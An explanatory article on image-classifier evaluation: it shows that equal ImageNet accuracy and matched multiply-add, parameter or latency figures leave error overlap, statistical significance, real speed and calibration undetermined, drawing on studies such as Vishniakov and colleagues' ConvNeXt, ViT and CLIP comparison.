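# Why ImageNet accuracy and computational cost do not explain how image classifiers differ

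## How an image classifier gets its two headline numbers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "water bottle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose coefficients, called weights, are learned from example images. Researchers usually compare classifiers by two numbers. One is accuracy on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The other is computational cost, which they measure either as the number of multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) needed to process one image or as latency, the time that takes on a given device.

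*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) deliberately compared models with similar accuracy and compute, and found that they still differed in the mistakes they made, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and how well they transferred to new tasks. Much of what we can infer about two models from equal accuracy follows from how accuracy is calculated.

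### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. The network uses these to compute 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class. A formula called the softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. With only three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the results would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The class with the highest value becomes the label, and Vishniakov and colleagues, like most researchers, call this highest value the model's confidence.

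Halving all three scores in the example would lower the confidence from 0.87 to 0.67 but leave the label unchanged. Accuracy depends only on the label, so two models with the same label for each image have the same accuracy, even if one is far more confident.

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the order it performs them in. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, and each filter gives a high value where it meets a certain local pattern. The network stacks many layers of these filters, and later layers combine patterns over larger areas. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, is the usual baseline.

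A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted mix of all the others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this works without a convolutional network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the steps. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a matrix of weights to get a vector, adds a vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra "class" vector into the sequence. After the attention layers, it computes the scores from the class vector alone.

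CLIP is a training method whose image network can be a CNN or a ViT. It trains that network together with a text network on pairs of images and captions, so that an image and its caption end up with similar vectors. To classify an image, researchers feed the 1,000 class names to the text network and choose the name whose vector is closest to the image's. They call this "zero-shot" use because the model was not trained on labelled ImageNet examples. The best model in the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reached 76.2% this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

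ImageNet accuracy is measured on a checkpoint, which is one trained set of weights for an architecture. An architecture such as ResNet-50 can have any number of checkpoints, and their accuracies can differ. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained ResNet-50 dozens of times with different settings. Most versions reached between 74% and 77% accuracy, but one reached only 29.9% because it used an extreme setting of a technique that blanks out blocks of the network's internal values during training.

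### ImageNet and its validation set

Researchers compare classifiers on a small part of ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in the full collection under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 classes, and "ImageNet" in a paper on classifiers nearly always means that subset. Its classes have not changed since 2012 and include 120 breeds of dog. ImageNet's download page lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for the subset.

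The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each one showed a given concept. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The validation set has 50 images per class.

The organisers kept the test labels secret, so a test score required a submission to their server. The validation labels are public, and anyone can compute a validation score in minutes. Researchers began using the validation set as a test set early. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, did so for most of its experiments. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observed in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set, which could in principle inflate scores.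 The contest's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification track.

Those contest figures are top-5 errors, while most comparisons today use top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label matches the dataset's label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the dataset's label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. The organisers used the looser measure because each image has only one label but may show several objects. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a model that puts "apple" first has not made much of a mistake. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contest entries ranked in the same order on both measures, but this need not be true of every pair of models. The CLIP model that tied with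 ResNet-50 on top-1 had a top-5 accuracy of 95%, the same as Inception-V4, a stronger CNN.

Accuracy and computation also depend on how a tester feeds images into the model. The tester can use one central crop, or average the outputs over ten crops of the same picture, which takes ten times the computation. *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (Canziani, Culurciello and Paszke, 2016) collected published top-5 errors for two contest networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. VGG-16 had the lower error with one crop (8.70% against 10.07%) but the higher error with ten (9.33% against 9.15%). Oddly, VGG-16 got worse with more crops, and the figures may well come from different evaluations. That strengthens the case for the paper's decision to compare all networks on single-crop scores from one source.

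### What equal accuracy leaves open

Take two models, A and B, that each score 76% on the validation set. Each gets 38,000 images right and misses 12,000. Every image falls into one of four cells:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | both right | only A right | 38,000 |
| **A wrong** | only B right | both wrong | 12,000 |
| **Total** | 38,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 |

The two accuracies fix the row and column totals, the margins of the table. They do not fix the cells. Because the margins are equal, "only A right" and "only B right" must hold the same number of images, but that number can be anything from 0 to 12,000, and the other two cells follow from it. Here are the two extremes, with the case of statistically independent errors between them:

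| | Same misses | Independent misses | No shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 38,000 | 28,880 | 26,000 |
| Only A right | 0 | 9,120 | 12,000 |
| Only B right | 0 | 9,120 | 12,000 |
| Both wrong | 12,000 | 2,880 | 0 |
| Images on which correctness differs | 0 | 18,240 (36%) | 24,000 (48%) |

If two models with 76% accuracy each miss the same images, they never differ in correctness, though they may still give different wrong labels. If their misses do not overlap, exactly one of them is right on 48% of the images. Matching computational costs do not narrow this range of 0 to 48%, because cost does not measure which images each model gets right.

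Real pairs sit well inside the range. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and counted, for many other models of about the same accuracy, the images that exactly one of the two got right:

| Compared with a ResNet-50 at 76.5% | Top-1 accuracy | Exactly one model right | Images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again from a new random start | 76.2% | 8.5% | 4,250 |
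| EfficientNet-B0 (CNN) | 76.9% | 11.4% | 5,680 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 14.7% | 7,360 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | 76.6% | 21.4% | 10,700 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot (a Google model, also trained on image and text pairs) | 75.5% | 23.0% | 11,475 |

As a baseline, the first row shows that two training runs of the same network produce models that differ in correctness on 4,250 images. The CLIP model and the ResNet-50 differ on two and a half times as many, although their accuracies are only 0.07 points apart. Both get roughly 32,900 images right, both miss roughly 6,400, and each model alone gets about 5,350 right. If their errors were independent, they would differ on 36% of images, so these two very differently trained models still share far more mistakes than chance would predict.

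Models of the same generation tend to agree more than that. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors were independent. Some of the remaining 15% is unavoidable, because the models' accuracies varied widely and two models with different accuracies can't be right on all the same images. Mania and Sra (2020) separated out that part in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* The share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong equals 1, minus the accuracy gap, minus twice the share that only the weaker model gets right. Among the same 66 models, that last share was always below 9%, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. For the ResNet-50 and the zero-shot CLIP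 model it is about 10.7%, higher than for any pair in the older collection. Most of the 66 models had learned from ImageNet's labels in much the same way, so their similarity does not show that classifiers in general are this similar.

### How much a small gap means

The validation set has 50,000 images, so one percentage point is 500 images and a lead of 0.1 points means 50 more correct labels. That difference is certain for these images. Uncertainty arises when we treat them as a random sample from a larger pool of similar photographs and estimate how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.76 and n = 50,000 this is 0.0019, or 0.19 points, about 95 images, and the usual 95% interval is ±0.37 points. Recht and colleagues give an interval of this width for DenseNet-161, a CNN with 77.1% accuracy, of 76.8% to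 77.5%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of a model with 50% accuracy on a 164-question exam, for which the same formula gives a standard error of 4 points. A single ImageNet class has only 50 validation images, so at 76% accuracy the standard error is 6 points, and a claim that one model is better at a class such as whippets needs a lot of care.

When two models have labelled the same images, the gap between their accuracies depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. If q is the share of those images among all n, the standard error of the gap is very nearly √(q/n). For the two trainings of ResNet-50, q is 8.5% and the standard error is 0.13 points. For ResNet-50 and zero-shot CLIP, q is 21.4% and the standard error is 0.21 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images would give 0.27 points for either pair.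 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written for language models, calls this reduction "free" and recommends the paired calculation wherever it is feasible.

McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) covers in detail, uses the same two cells. It squares the difference between them and divides by their sum; a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The two ResNet-50s differ by 0.3 points, or 150 images, and exactly one of them is right on 4,250 images. That gives 150² / 4,250 = 5.3, which is significant. For ResNet-50 and zero-shot CLIP, where exactly one is right on 10,700 images, a gap of 150 would give 150² / 10,700 = 2.1, which is not. The smallest significant gap therefore depends on the sum of the two cells, which can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone.

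The two ResNet-50 checkpoints have the same architecture and training settings and differ only in their random starting point, yet the gap between them is statistically significant. The test compares only two particular checkpoints. A paper that reports a 0.3-point lead for a new architecture, after training it and the baseline once each, has not shown that the architecture caused the lead.

On smaller image sets, the opposite error, missing a real gap, is more likely. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which one model is truly 2 points better than another. With 500 test items, McNemar's test detects the gap only about a quarter of the time, and the gaps it detects overstate the true one by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, it detects the gap nearly 80% of the time.

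A non-significant gap therefore doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate. To support that claim, researchers need to choose a tolerance in advance and show that the gap lies inside it. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) did this for a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on 4,000 endoscopy images. The two scored 92.12% and 91.70%, and the 90% interval for the difference, from −0.33 to +1.18 points, fell well within the paper's tolerance of 3 points. This is about as good as evidence of equal accuracy gets on a set of this size. But with those two scores, exactly one of the models could be right on as little as 0.4% of the images or as much as 16%.

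## What computational cost measures and what it leaves out

Papers often plot accuracy against computation, using a type of chart that Canziani and colleagues introduced in 2016. Their chart showed 14 networks from four years of the ImageNet contest. The horizontal axis gives the number of operations a network needs for one image, and the vertical axis gives its top-1 accuracy with one central crop. Each network is a disc, and a larger disc means more parameters (weights). The best position is the top left, where a network reaches high accuracy with little computation.

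In Canziani and colleagues' chart, VGG-16 and VGG-19 lie far to the right of the other networks and have the largest discs. They called VGG "by far the most expensive architecture". The other networks form a steep line that starts to flatten at the newest Inception and ResNet models, which they took as a sign that extra computation was bringing smaller gains in accuracy. In a companion chart, they plotted operations against measured time on an Nvidia Jetson TX1, a small circuit board with a modest graphics processor (GPU). Because the points followed a straight line, they concluded that the operation count is a reliable estimate of running time. Many network designers made the same assumption. *Beyond MACs* (Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni, 2026) describes how the field came to seek the highest accuracy for the fewest multiply-adds, believing this would also give the best trade-off between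 accuracy and speed.

*Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Bianco, Cadene and colleagues, 2018) extended the chart to more than 40 networks. The most accurate, NASNet-A-Large (82.5%), still needed the most operations, but the networks no longer fell along a neat line. SENet-154 needed about three times the operations of SE-ResNeXt-101 and scored only one point higher (81.3% against 80.3%). Within the ResNet family, accuracy rose steadily as more layers added operations, from 69.6% with 18 layers to 78.3% with 152. Bianco and colleagues' conclusion that there seems to be no relationship between operations and accuracy is therefore too strong, but networks of different designs can differ a lot in accuracy at the same operation count.

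They also timed every network on two devices, the Jetson TX1 and a much more powerful desktop GPU, the Titan Xp. VGG-16 needs 15.5 billion multiply-adds per image and ResNet-152 needs 11.3 billion. On the Jetson, VGG-16 took 152 milliseconds and ResNet-152 took 125. On the Titan Xp, VGG-16 was almost three times as fast as ResNet-152, at 5.2 milliseconds against 14.3. A network's operation count is the same on both devices, so it can't explain why the order reversed.

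### Parameters, multiply-adds and latency

The number of parameters mostly determines the size of the model file and the memory the weights take up. Latency depends on the device and the software as well as the network, unlike the counts of parameters and multiply-adds. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, distinguish latency from throughput, the number of images processed per second. If a device finishes a batch of 100 images in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second but its latency is one second. A driver-assistance system needs low latency, while sorting a photo archive overnight requires high throughput.

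Many papers, including *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), count a multiply-add as one floating-point operation (FLOP). Ding and colleagues point out that hardware makers such as Nvidia usually count it as two, and Bianco and colleagues do the same. Some papers therefore report 4.1 billion FLOPs for a ResNet-50, and others report 8.2 billion. "MAC" is also ambiguous, since it can stand for multiply-accumulate or memory access cost.

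The multiply-adds in a convolutional layer can be counted by hand. Suppose a layer with 3×3 filters receives 256 channels, each a 14×14 grid of numbers, and produces another 256 channels of the same size. To compute one output number, the layer multiplies a 3×3 window in all 256 input channels by its weights and adds up the results, which takes 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 multiply-adds. There are 14 × 14 × 256 = 50,176 output numbers, so the layer uses about 115.6 million multiply-adds in total.

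A depthwise-separable convolution splits the work of a standard convolution into two steps. The depthwise step filters each channel separately, using 9 multiply-adds per output number. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position, using 256 multiply-adds per output number.

| | Multiply-adds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3×3 convolution | 115,605,504 | 589,824 |
| Depthwise step | 451,584 | 2,304 |
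| 1×1 step | 12,845,056 | 65,536 |
| Depthwise-separable total | 13,296,640 | 67,840 |

The separable version needs 8.7 times fewer multiply-adds and parameters. It computes a more restricted kind of function, but designers of small networks have found the trade-off worthwhile, and MobileNet and EfficientNet rely on it.

The two counts fall together here because the grid size stays the same. On a 28×28 grid, either version would need four times the multiply-adds with the same parameters, since the same filters slide over more positions. The effect is larger in Vision Transformers. Dehghani and colleagues compared versions of one ViT with different patch sizes. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the model has 86.5 million parameters, needs 78.5 billion multiply-adds and takes 7.17 milliseconds per image. With patches of 64 by 64, it has 95.3 million parameters, needs 0.93 billion multiply-adds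 and takes 0.11 milliseconds. The version with more parameters is 65 times faster because it processes far fewer patches.

### Why fewer multiply-adds do not save equal time

A processor also has to fetch numbers from memory and write results back, which on current hardware is often slower than the arithmetic. In the worked example, suppose that each input, weight and output moves once. The ordinary layer moves about 690,000 numbers. The separable layer has far fewer weights, but it must also write out the result of its first step and read it back in, so it moves about 269,000. It therefore moves 2.6 times fewer numbers, while doing 8.7 times less arithmetic. In a batch of 200 images, the weights move only once for the whole batch, and the separable layer then moves almost twice as many numbers per image as the ordinary one. Real processors are more complicated because they have several levels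 of memory, but the count shows why the time saved can be small.

GPUs also do thousands of multiplications at once, but the second step of a separable convolution can't process a value until the first step has produced it. Running many small steps in sequence leaves parts of the chip idle. Speed also depends on software. Common GPU libraries use the Winograd algorithm, which in its standard form cuts the multiplications in a 3×3 convolution to four ninths of the usual number.

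Ding and colleagues timed convolutions with 2,048 channels on an Nvidia 1080 Ti GPU. A 1×1 convolution took 84.5 milliseconds. A 3×3 convolution, which needs nine times as many multiply-adds, took 198.8 milliseconds, only 2.4 times as long. A depthwise-separable layer needs about one-ninth as many multiply-adds as the ordinary 3×3 layer, but it contains the same 1×1 convolution plus a depthwise step, so on this GPU it could be at most 2.4 times as fast.

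Nottebaum and colleagues tested whole networks on several devices. They built pairs of toy networks with similar throughput on a server GPU, one using ordinary convolutions and the other depthwise ones, with more layers and more channels. In the first pair the ordinary network needed 463 million multiply-adds and the depthwise one 42 million. These are the latencies for a single image, in milliseconds:

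| Device | Ordinary, 463 million | Depthwise, 42 million |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 (embedded GPU board) | 1.83 | 3.55 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 (ARM processor) | 12.58 | 17.71 |
| iPhone 13 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Titan RTX (desktop GPU) | 0.78 | 0.24 |

The depthwise network used one-eleventh as many multiply-adds as the ordinary network but was slower on two of the four devices. It did best on the desktop GPU, where it was about three times as fast. Nottebaum and colleagues attribute this result to the desktop GPU's higher memory bandwidth, which depthwise convolutions depend on. In their most uneven pair, on the Jetson TX2, the ordinary network performed about 31 times as many multiply-adds per millisecond as the depthwise one, calculated from the reported counts and times (the paper's text gives 34).

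Ordinary convolutions, not just depthwise ones, can take different amounts of time for the same number of multiply-adds. In one case, the same researchers compared a layer with 24 channels on a 224×224 grid to one with 196 channels on a 28×28 grid. The first took 1.7 times as long on the Jetson and 1.4 times as long on the Raspberry Pi.

Among trained networks, the LowFormer paper reports that BiFormer-T, a transformer, needs 40% fewer multiply-adds than LowFormer-B2 at nearly the same accuracy (81.4% against 81.6%), but takes 61.3 milliseconds on the Jetson against 21.6. This comparison favours LowFormer, which was designed to run fast on such devices. Comparing two of its competitors avoids that problem, and shows that which model is faster can depend on the device. EfficientMod-xs (78.3%) needs 773 million multiply-adds and MobileOne-S3 (78.1%) needs 1,895 million. MobileOne-S3 is faster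 on the Jetson, at 11.8 milliseconds against 17.7, but EfficientMod-xs is faster on the Raspberry Pi, at 53.8 against 74.2.

Some operations barely add to the count but can slow a network considerably. *MobileOne* (Vasu, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) timed a 30-layer CNN on an iPhone 12, changing only its activation function, a simple operation applied to each number between layers. The network took 1.53 milliseconds with the standard choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and 273 milliseconds with DynamicReLU-A. In a separate test, adding skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and need no multiplications, raised the time from 1.53 to 2.62 milliseconds.

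### How far the cost measures agree

If the measures ranked networks in the same order, it would matter little which one a paper reported. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that they do. It compared the number of parameters, the memory required and the theoretical FLOPs of 326 image classifiers, and found rank correlations above 0.85 between every pair of measures. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put models in exactly the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The paper therefore used the parameter count as its measure of cost.

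Vasu and colleagues compared FLOPs and parameter counts with measured latency for a set of networks built for efficiency. On an iPhone 12, the rank correlation with latency was 0.47 for FLOPs and 0.30 for parameters. On a desktop processor, there was almost no relationship, with correlations of 0.06 for FLOPs and 0.07 for parameters.

These results are compatible. Hesse and colleagues left running time out of their correlations because it depends on hardware and implementation, and they advise caution in treating the parameter count as a measure of efficiency. The studies also cover different ranges of model size. The collection of 326 models includes very small and very large ones, and a model with fifty times the parameters will nearly always need more arithmetic. Vasu and colleagues looked only at networks meant to be light, where fewer comparisons are that easy. A high correlation over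 a wide range helps to tell a small model from a huge one, but it helps much less in choosing between two models of about the same size, which is what most papers use it for.

Dehghani and colleagues compared several families of networks and found that the family with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost depended on how they measured cost. EfficientNets did best on parameters and FLOPs, while Swin Transformers, which use attention within local windows of the image, did best on throughput on a V100 GPU. EfficientNets were designed by an automated search that optimised for FLOPs, so it isn't surprising that they do best on that measure. Within a single family the measures mostly agree, as Nottebaum and colleagues also found on the Jetson TX2. This may be why Canziani and colleagues saw such a straight line between operation count and inference time in 2016, since most of their 14 networks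 were built from ordinary convolutions.

There are exceptions even within a family. Dehghani and colleagues made a ViT larger by adding layers or by widening them. A 48-layer version looked clearly better than a wide version with similar FLOPs and parameters. When compared by measured time, the wide version was not necessarily worse, because more of its work can run in parallel. The researchers recommend reporting every available cost measure and limiting efficiency claims to the set-up in which they were measured.

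### Cost belongs to the architecture

Better measurement would solve the problems described so far, but even a perfect measure of cost would reveal little about what a classifier does with an image, because cost depends on the architecture, while behaviour also depends on the weights. Multiplying by 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7. Standard software even multiplies by zero, which is one reason that setting most of a network's weights to zero speeds it up much less than expected from the lower FLOP count.

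All checkpoints of an architecture therefore have the same cost at a given input size. The documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50* lists two checkpoints, each with 25,557,032 parameters and 4.09 billion multiply-adds. Their top-1 accuracies are 76.13% and 80.86%, so the second classifies over 2,300 more validation images correctly. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* lists 18 plain ResNet-50 checkpoints tested at 224 by 224 pixels. All need 4.1 billion multiply-adds, and their measured speeds range from 3,450 to 3,461 images per second. Their accuracies range from 76.13% to 81.18%, mostly because their training recipes differ. Canziani and colleagues' chart of accuracy against operations doesn't show this kind of spread because it has one disc per architecture.

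This holds only if the input size stays fixed. One of the 18 checkpoints scores 80.38% at 224 pixels and 81.22% at 288 pixels, where it needs 6.8 billion multiply-adds. The architectural details have to match too. Hugging Face also lists a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation instead of the usual batch normalisation. Group normalisation rescales a layer's values with statistics computed afresh for each image, whereas batch normalisation uses stored statistics once training is over. This version has the same 25.6 million parameters and 4.1 billion multiply-adds as the plain one, but processes only 1,109 images per second.

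Two networks can also compute the same function with different amounts of computation. Ding and colleagues built their RepVGG networks around this, using a technique called structural re-parameterisation. During training, each block passes its input through three parallel branches and adds the results. One branch is a 3×3 convolution, one is a 1×1 convolution, and the third leaves the input unchanged. Each branch ends in batch normalisation. The branches make the network easier to train well, but they slow it down because the device has to run several small operations and keep their results in memory until it adds them.

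After training, a short calculation folds the three branches into one 3×3 convolution:

1. Batch normalisation now only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so the convolution before it can absorb both numbers into its own weights.
2. A 1×1 filter is the same as a 3×3 filter with zeros everywhere except the centre.
3. The branch that leaves its input unchanged is a 1×1 convolution too, with a weight of 1 from each channel to itself and 0 from every other channel.
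4. Convolution is linear, so adding the outputs of three convolutions of the same input gives the same result as one convolution whose filter is the sum of the three filters.

Apart from rounding, the folded network gives every image the same scores as the original, and so the same labels and confidence. The RepVGG-B0 version is 75.14% accurate in either form. On a 1080 Ti it processes 1,061 images per second before folding and 1,817 after. The 1×1 branch accounts for only about a tenth of the multiply-adds, so most of the speedup comes from factors that multiply-adds don't measure.

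Ding and colleagues also trained RepVGG-B0 with some of the extra branches missing. It reached 72.39% accuracy with none of them, 73.15% with only the 1×1 branch, and 74.79% with only the branch that passes the input through unchanged. After folding, all of these networks have the same structure and cost as the full version, so the 2.75 points between the worst of them and the full version come entirely from the weights.

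EfficientNet-B0 reached 75.11% accuracy in the same experiments, only 15 correctly classified images fewer than the folded RepVGG-B0. It needs 0.4 billion multiply-adds and RepVGG-B0 needs 3.1 billion, but RepVGG-B0 is more than twice as fast on the 1080 Ti, at 1,817 images per second against 829. Ding and colleagues designed RepVGG for GPUs and specialised chips, and they acknowledge that networks such as MobileNet may be the better choice on low-power devices. MobileOne uses the same folding technique but is designed for phones. The published speeds for both RepVGG and MobileOne are for the folded networks, so timing either model before folding its branches gives the wrong speed, even though the predicted labels are correct.

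## Four models matched on accuracy and cost

Vishniakov and colleagues compared four publicly available pretrained models matched on accuracy and compute. Two are ViT-B/16 networks ("B" stands for the base size), and two are ConvNeXt-B, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers. Many earlier studies had compared a ViT with a ResNet, which put the CNN at a disadvantage because a ResNet is an older design and is usually trained with a weaker recipe.

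For each architecture they took one supervised model, which learned from labelled images, and one CLIP model:

| Model | Training data | Multiply-adds | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 17.5 billion | 87 million | 85.5% |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 15.4 billion | 89 million | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT | LAION-400M | 17.5 billion | 87 million | 67.0% |
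| CLIP ConvNeXt | LAION-400M | 15.4 billion | 89 million | 66.3% |

ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, and LAION-400M is a set of 400 million image and caption pairs from the web.

All four models are about the same size, and the ViTs need 14% more multiply-adds than the ConvNeXts. The accuracies match only within each training method. The two supervised models tie and the two CLIP models are 0.7 points apart, but the supervised models score higher than the CLIP models by 18.5 points for the ViTs and 19.2 for the ConvNeXts. The supervised models had a final round of training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the CLIP models classified zero-shot. The best of the larger CLIP models in the study's appendix reached 78.6%, below the 82.9% of the smallest supervised ConvNeXt.

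The study therefore controls for accuracy and computational cost when comparing ViT with ConvNeXt. Its comparison of supervised training with CLIP is much less controlled, because any difference there may reflect the accuracy gap of 18 or 19 points.

### Mistakes by factor

To sort mistakes by their likely cause, Vishniakov and colleagues used annotations from *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022). Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class, the ones a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. They then ticked whichever of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, colour, or another object blocking the view. Each image had one annotator.

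The error ratio for a factor is the model's error rate on images with that factor, divided by its error rate on all images. All four models had their highest ratio on texture, which covers objects with an unusual surface, such as a sheared sheep. Smaller objects, blocked objects, and unusual shapes or subtypes also gave high ratios for every model.

ViT and ConvNeXt had nearly equal error ratios when trained the same way. Averaged over the factors, the ratio was 1.45 for the supervised ViT and 1.43 for the supervised ConvNeXt, compared with 1.19 for the CLIP ViT and 1.23 for the CLIP ConvNeXt. Lower is better, and Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that CLIP models make fewer mistakes relative to their ImageNet accuracy.

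Because the ratio is relative to each model's overall error, a model can have a better (lower) ratio than another and still get many more of the same images wrong. Suppose a supervised model has an overall error of 14.5% and gets 29% of the unusual-texture images wrong. Its ratio is 29 / 14.5 = 2.0. A CLIP model with an overall error of 33% that gets 49.5% of the same images wrong has a ratio of 49.5 / 33 = 1.5. The ratio is also capped, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The CLIP model's ratio can't go above about 3.0, while the supervised model's could in principle reach 6.9.

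Multiplying each model's reported average ratio by its overall error gives its average error rate per factor. This rate is about 21% for both supervised models, 39% for the CLIP ViT and 41% for the CLIP ConvNeXt. Within CLIP, too, the largest ViT in the appendix has a worse ratio than the base one (1.31 against 1.19) but a lower average error per factor, about 30%.

A better approach is to ask whether a model does better on a factor than its overall accuracy would predict. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that this prediction is usually good. Among 209 models, those with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor, which supports using overall accuracy as a summary. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, applied this approach to 83 CLIP models and 127 other ImageNet models, fitting a trend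 line for each of ten factors. The CLIP models were above the trend on six factors, including shape and texture, so part of their advantage remains after accounting for overall accuracy, but they were below it on pose and partial view.

The few factors on which ViT and ConvNeXt differed deserve little weight. The supervised pair differed on style and person blocking, and the CLIP pair on multiple objects, style and darker lighting. A person blocks the view in only 105 validation images and is the main factor in 60. Style is the main factor in 44 images and multiple objects in 41. With 60 images and an error rate of 29%, the standard error is 5.9 points. For a model with 14.5% overall error, that is 0.4 in the ratio of the factor's error rate to the overall rate.

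### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

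ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, so its accuracy on them is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A second model with the same 72 right answers could give the first group a confidence of 0.8 and have an ECE of 0. Both models would have an accuracy of 72%.

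Vishniakov and colleagues computed the ECE with 15 bins on the ImageNet validation set and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes:

| ECE (lower is better) | Supervised ConvNeXt | Supervised ViT | CLIP ConvNeXt | CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.141 | 0.133 |

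The supervised ConvNeXt is the best calibrated of the four models on both the ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-R, although it ties with the supervised ViT on accuracy. The CLIP models are overconfident on both sets. Across all sizes in the study, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE on the validation set in six of seven pairings with a ViT. CLIP models were not always worse calibrated than supervised ones. The larger CLIP models, which were trained on two billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million, had lower ECEs on the validation set than the supervised models of the same architecture and size class (0.017 against 0.029 for the large ConvNeXts, for example), but clearly higher ECEs on ImageNet-R.

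These results contradict *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). That study of 180 models found that ViTs and other networks without convolutions were among the best calibrated, and that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. It concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, partly because the ECE of ResNet-type models hardly changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185) as the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

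Vishniakov and colleagues offer an explanation for each disagreement. Minderer and colleagues tested older CNNs, not ConvNeXt, and used OpenAI's CLIP checkpoints, whereas Vishniakov and colleagues used checkpoints from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. In the two pairs of base models, ECE differs more between a supervised and a CLIP model of the same architecture than between architectures, which suggests that training matters more than architecture for calibration.

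The explanation for CLIP holds up well. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on OpenAI's image collection and those trained on LAION clustered separately on calibration. Models trained on a small LAION subset of 80 million pairs were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

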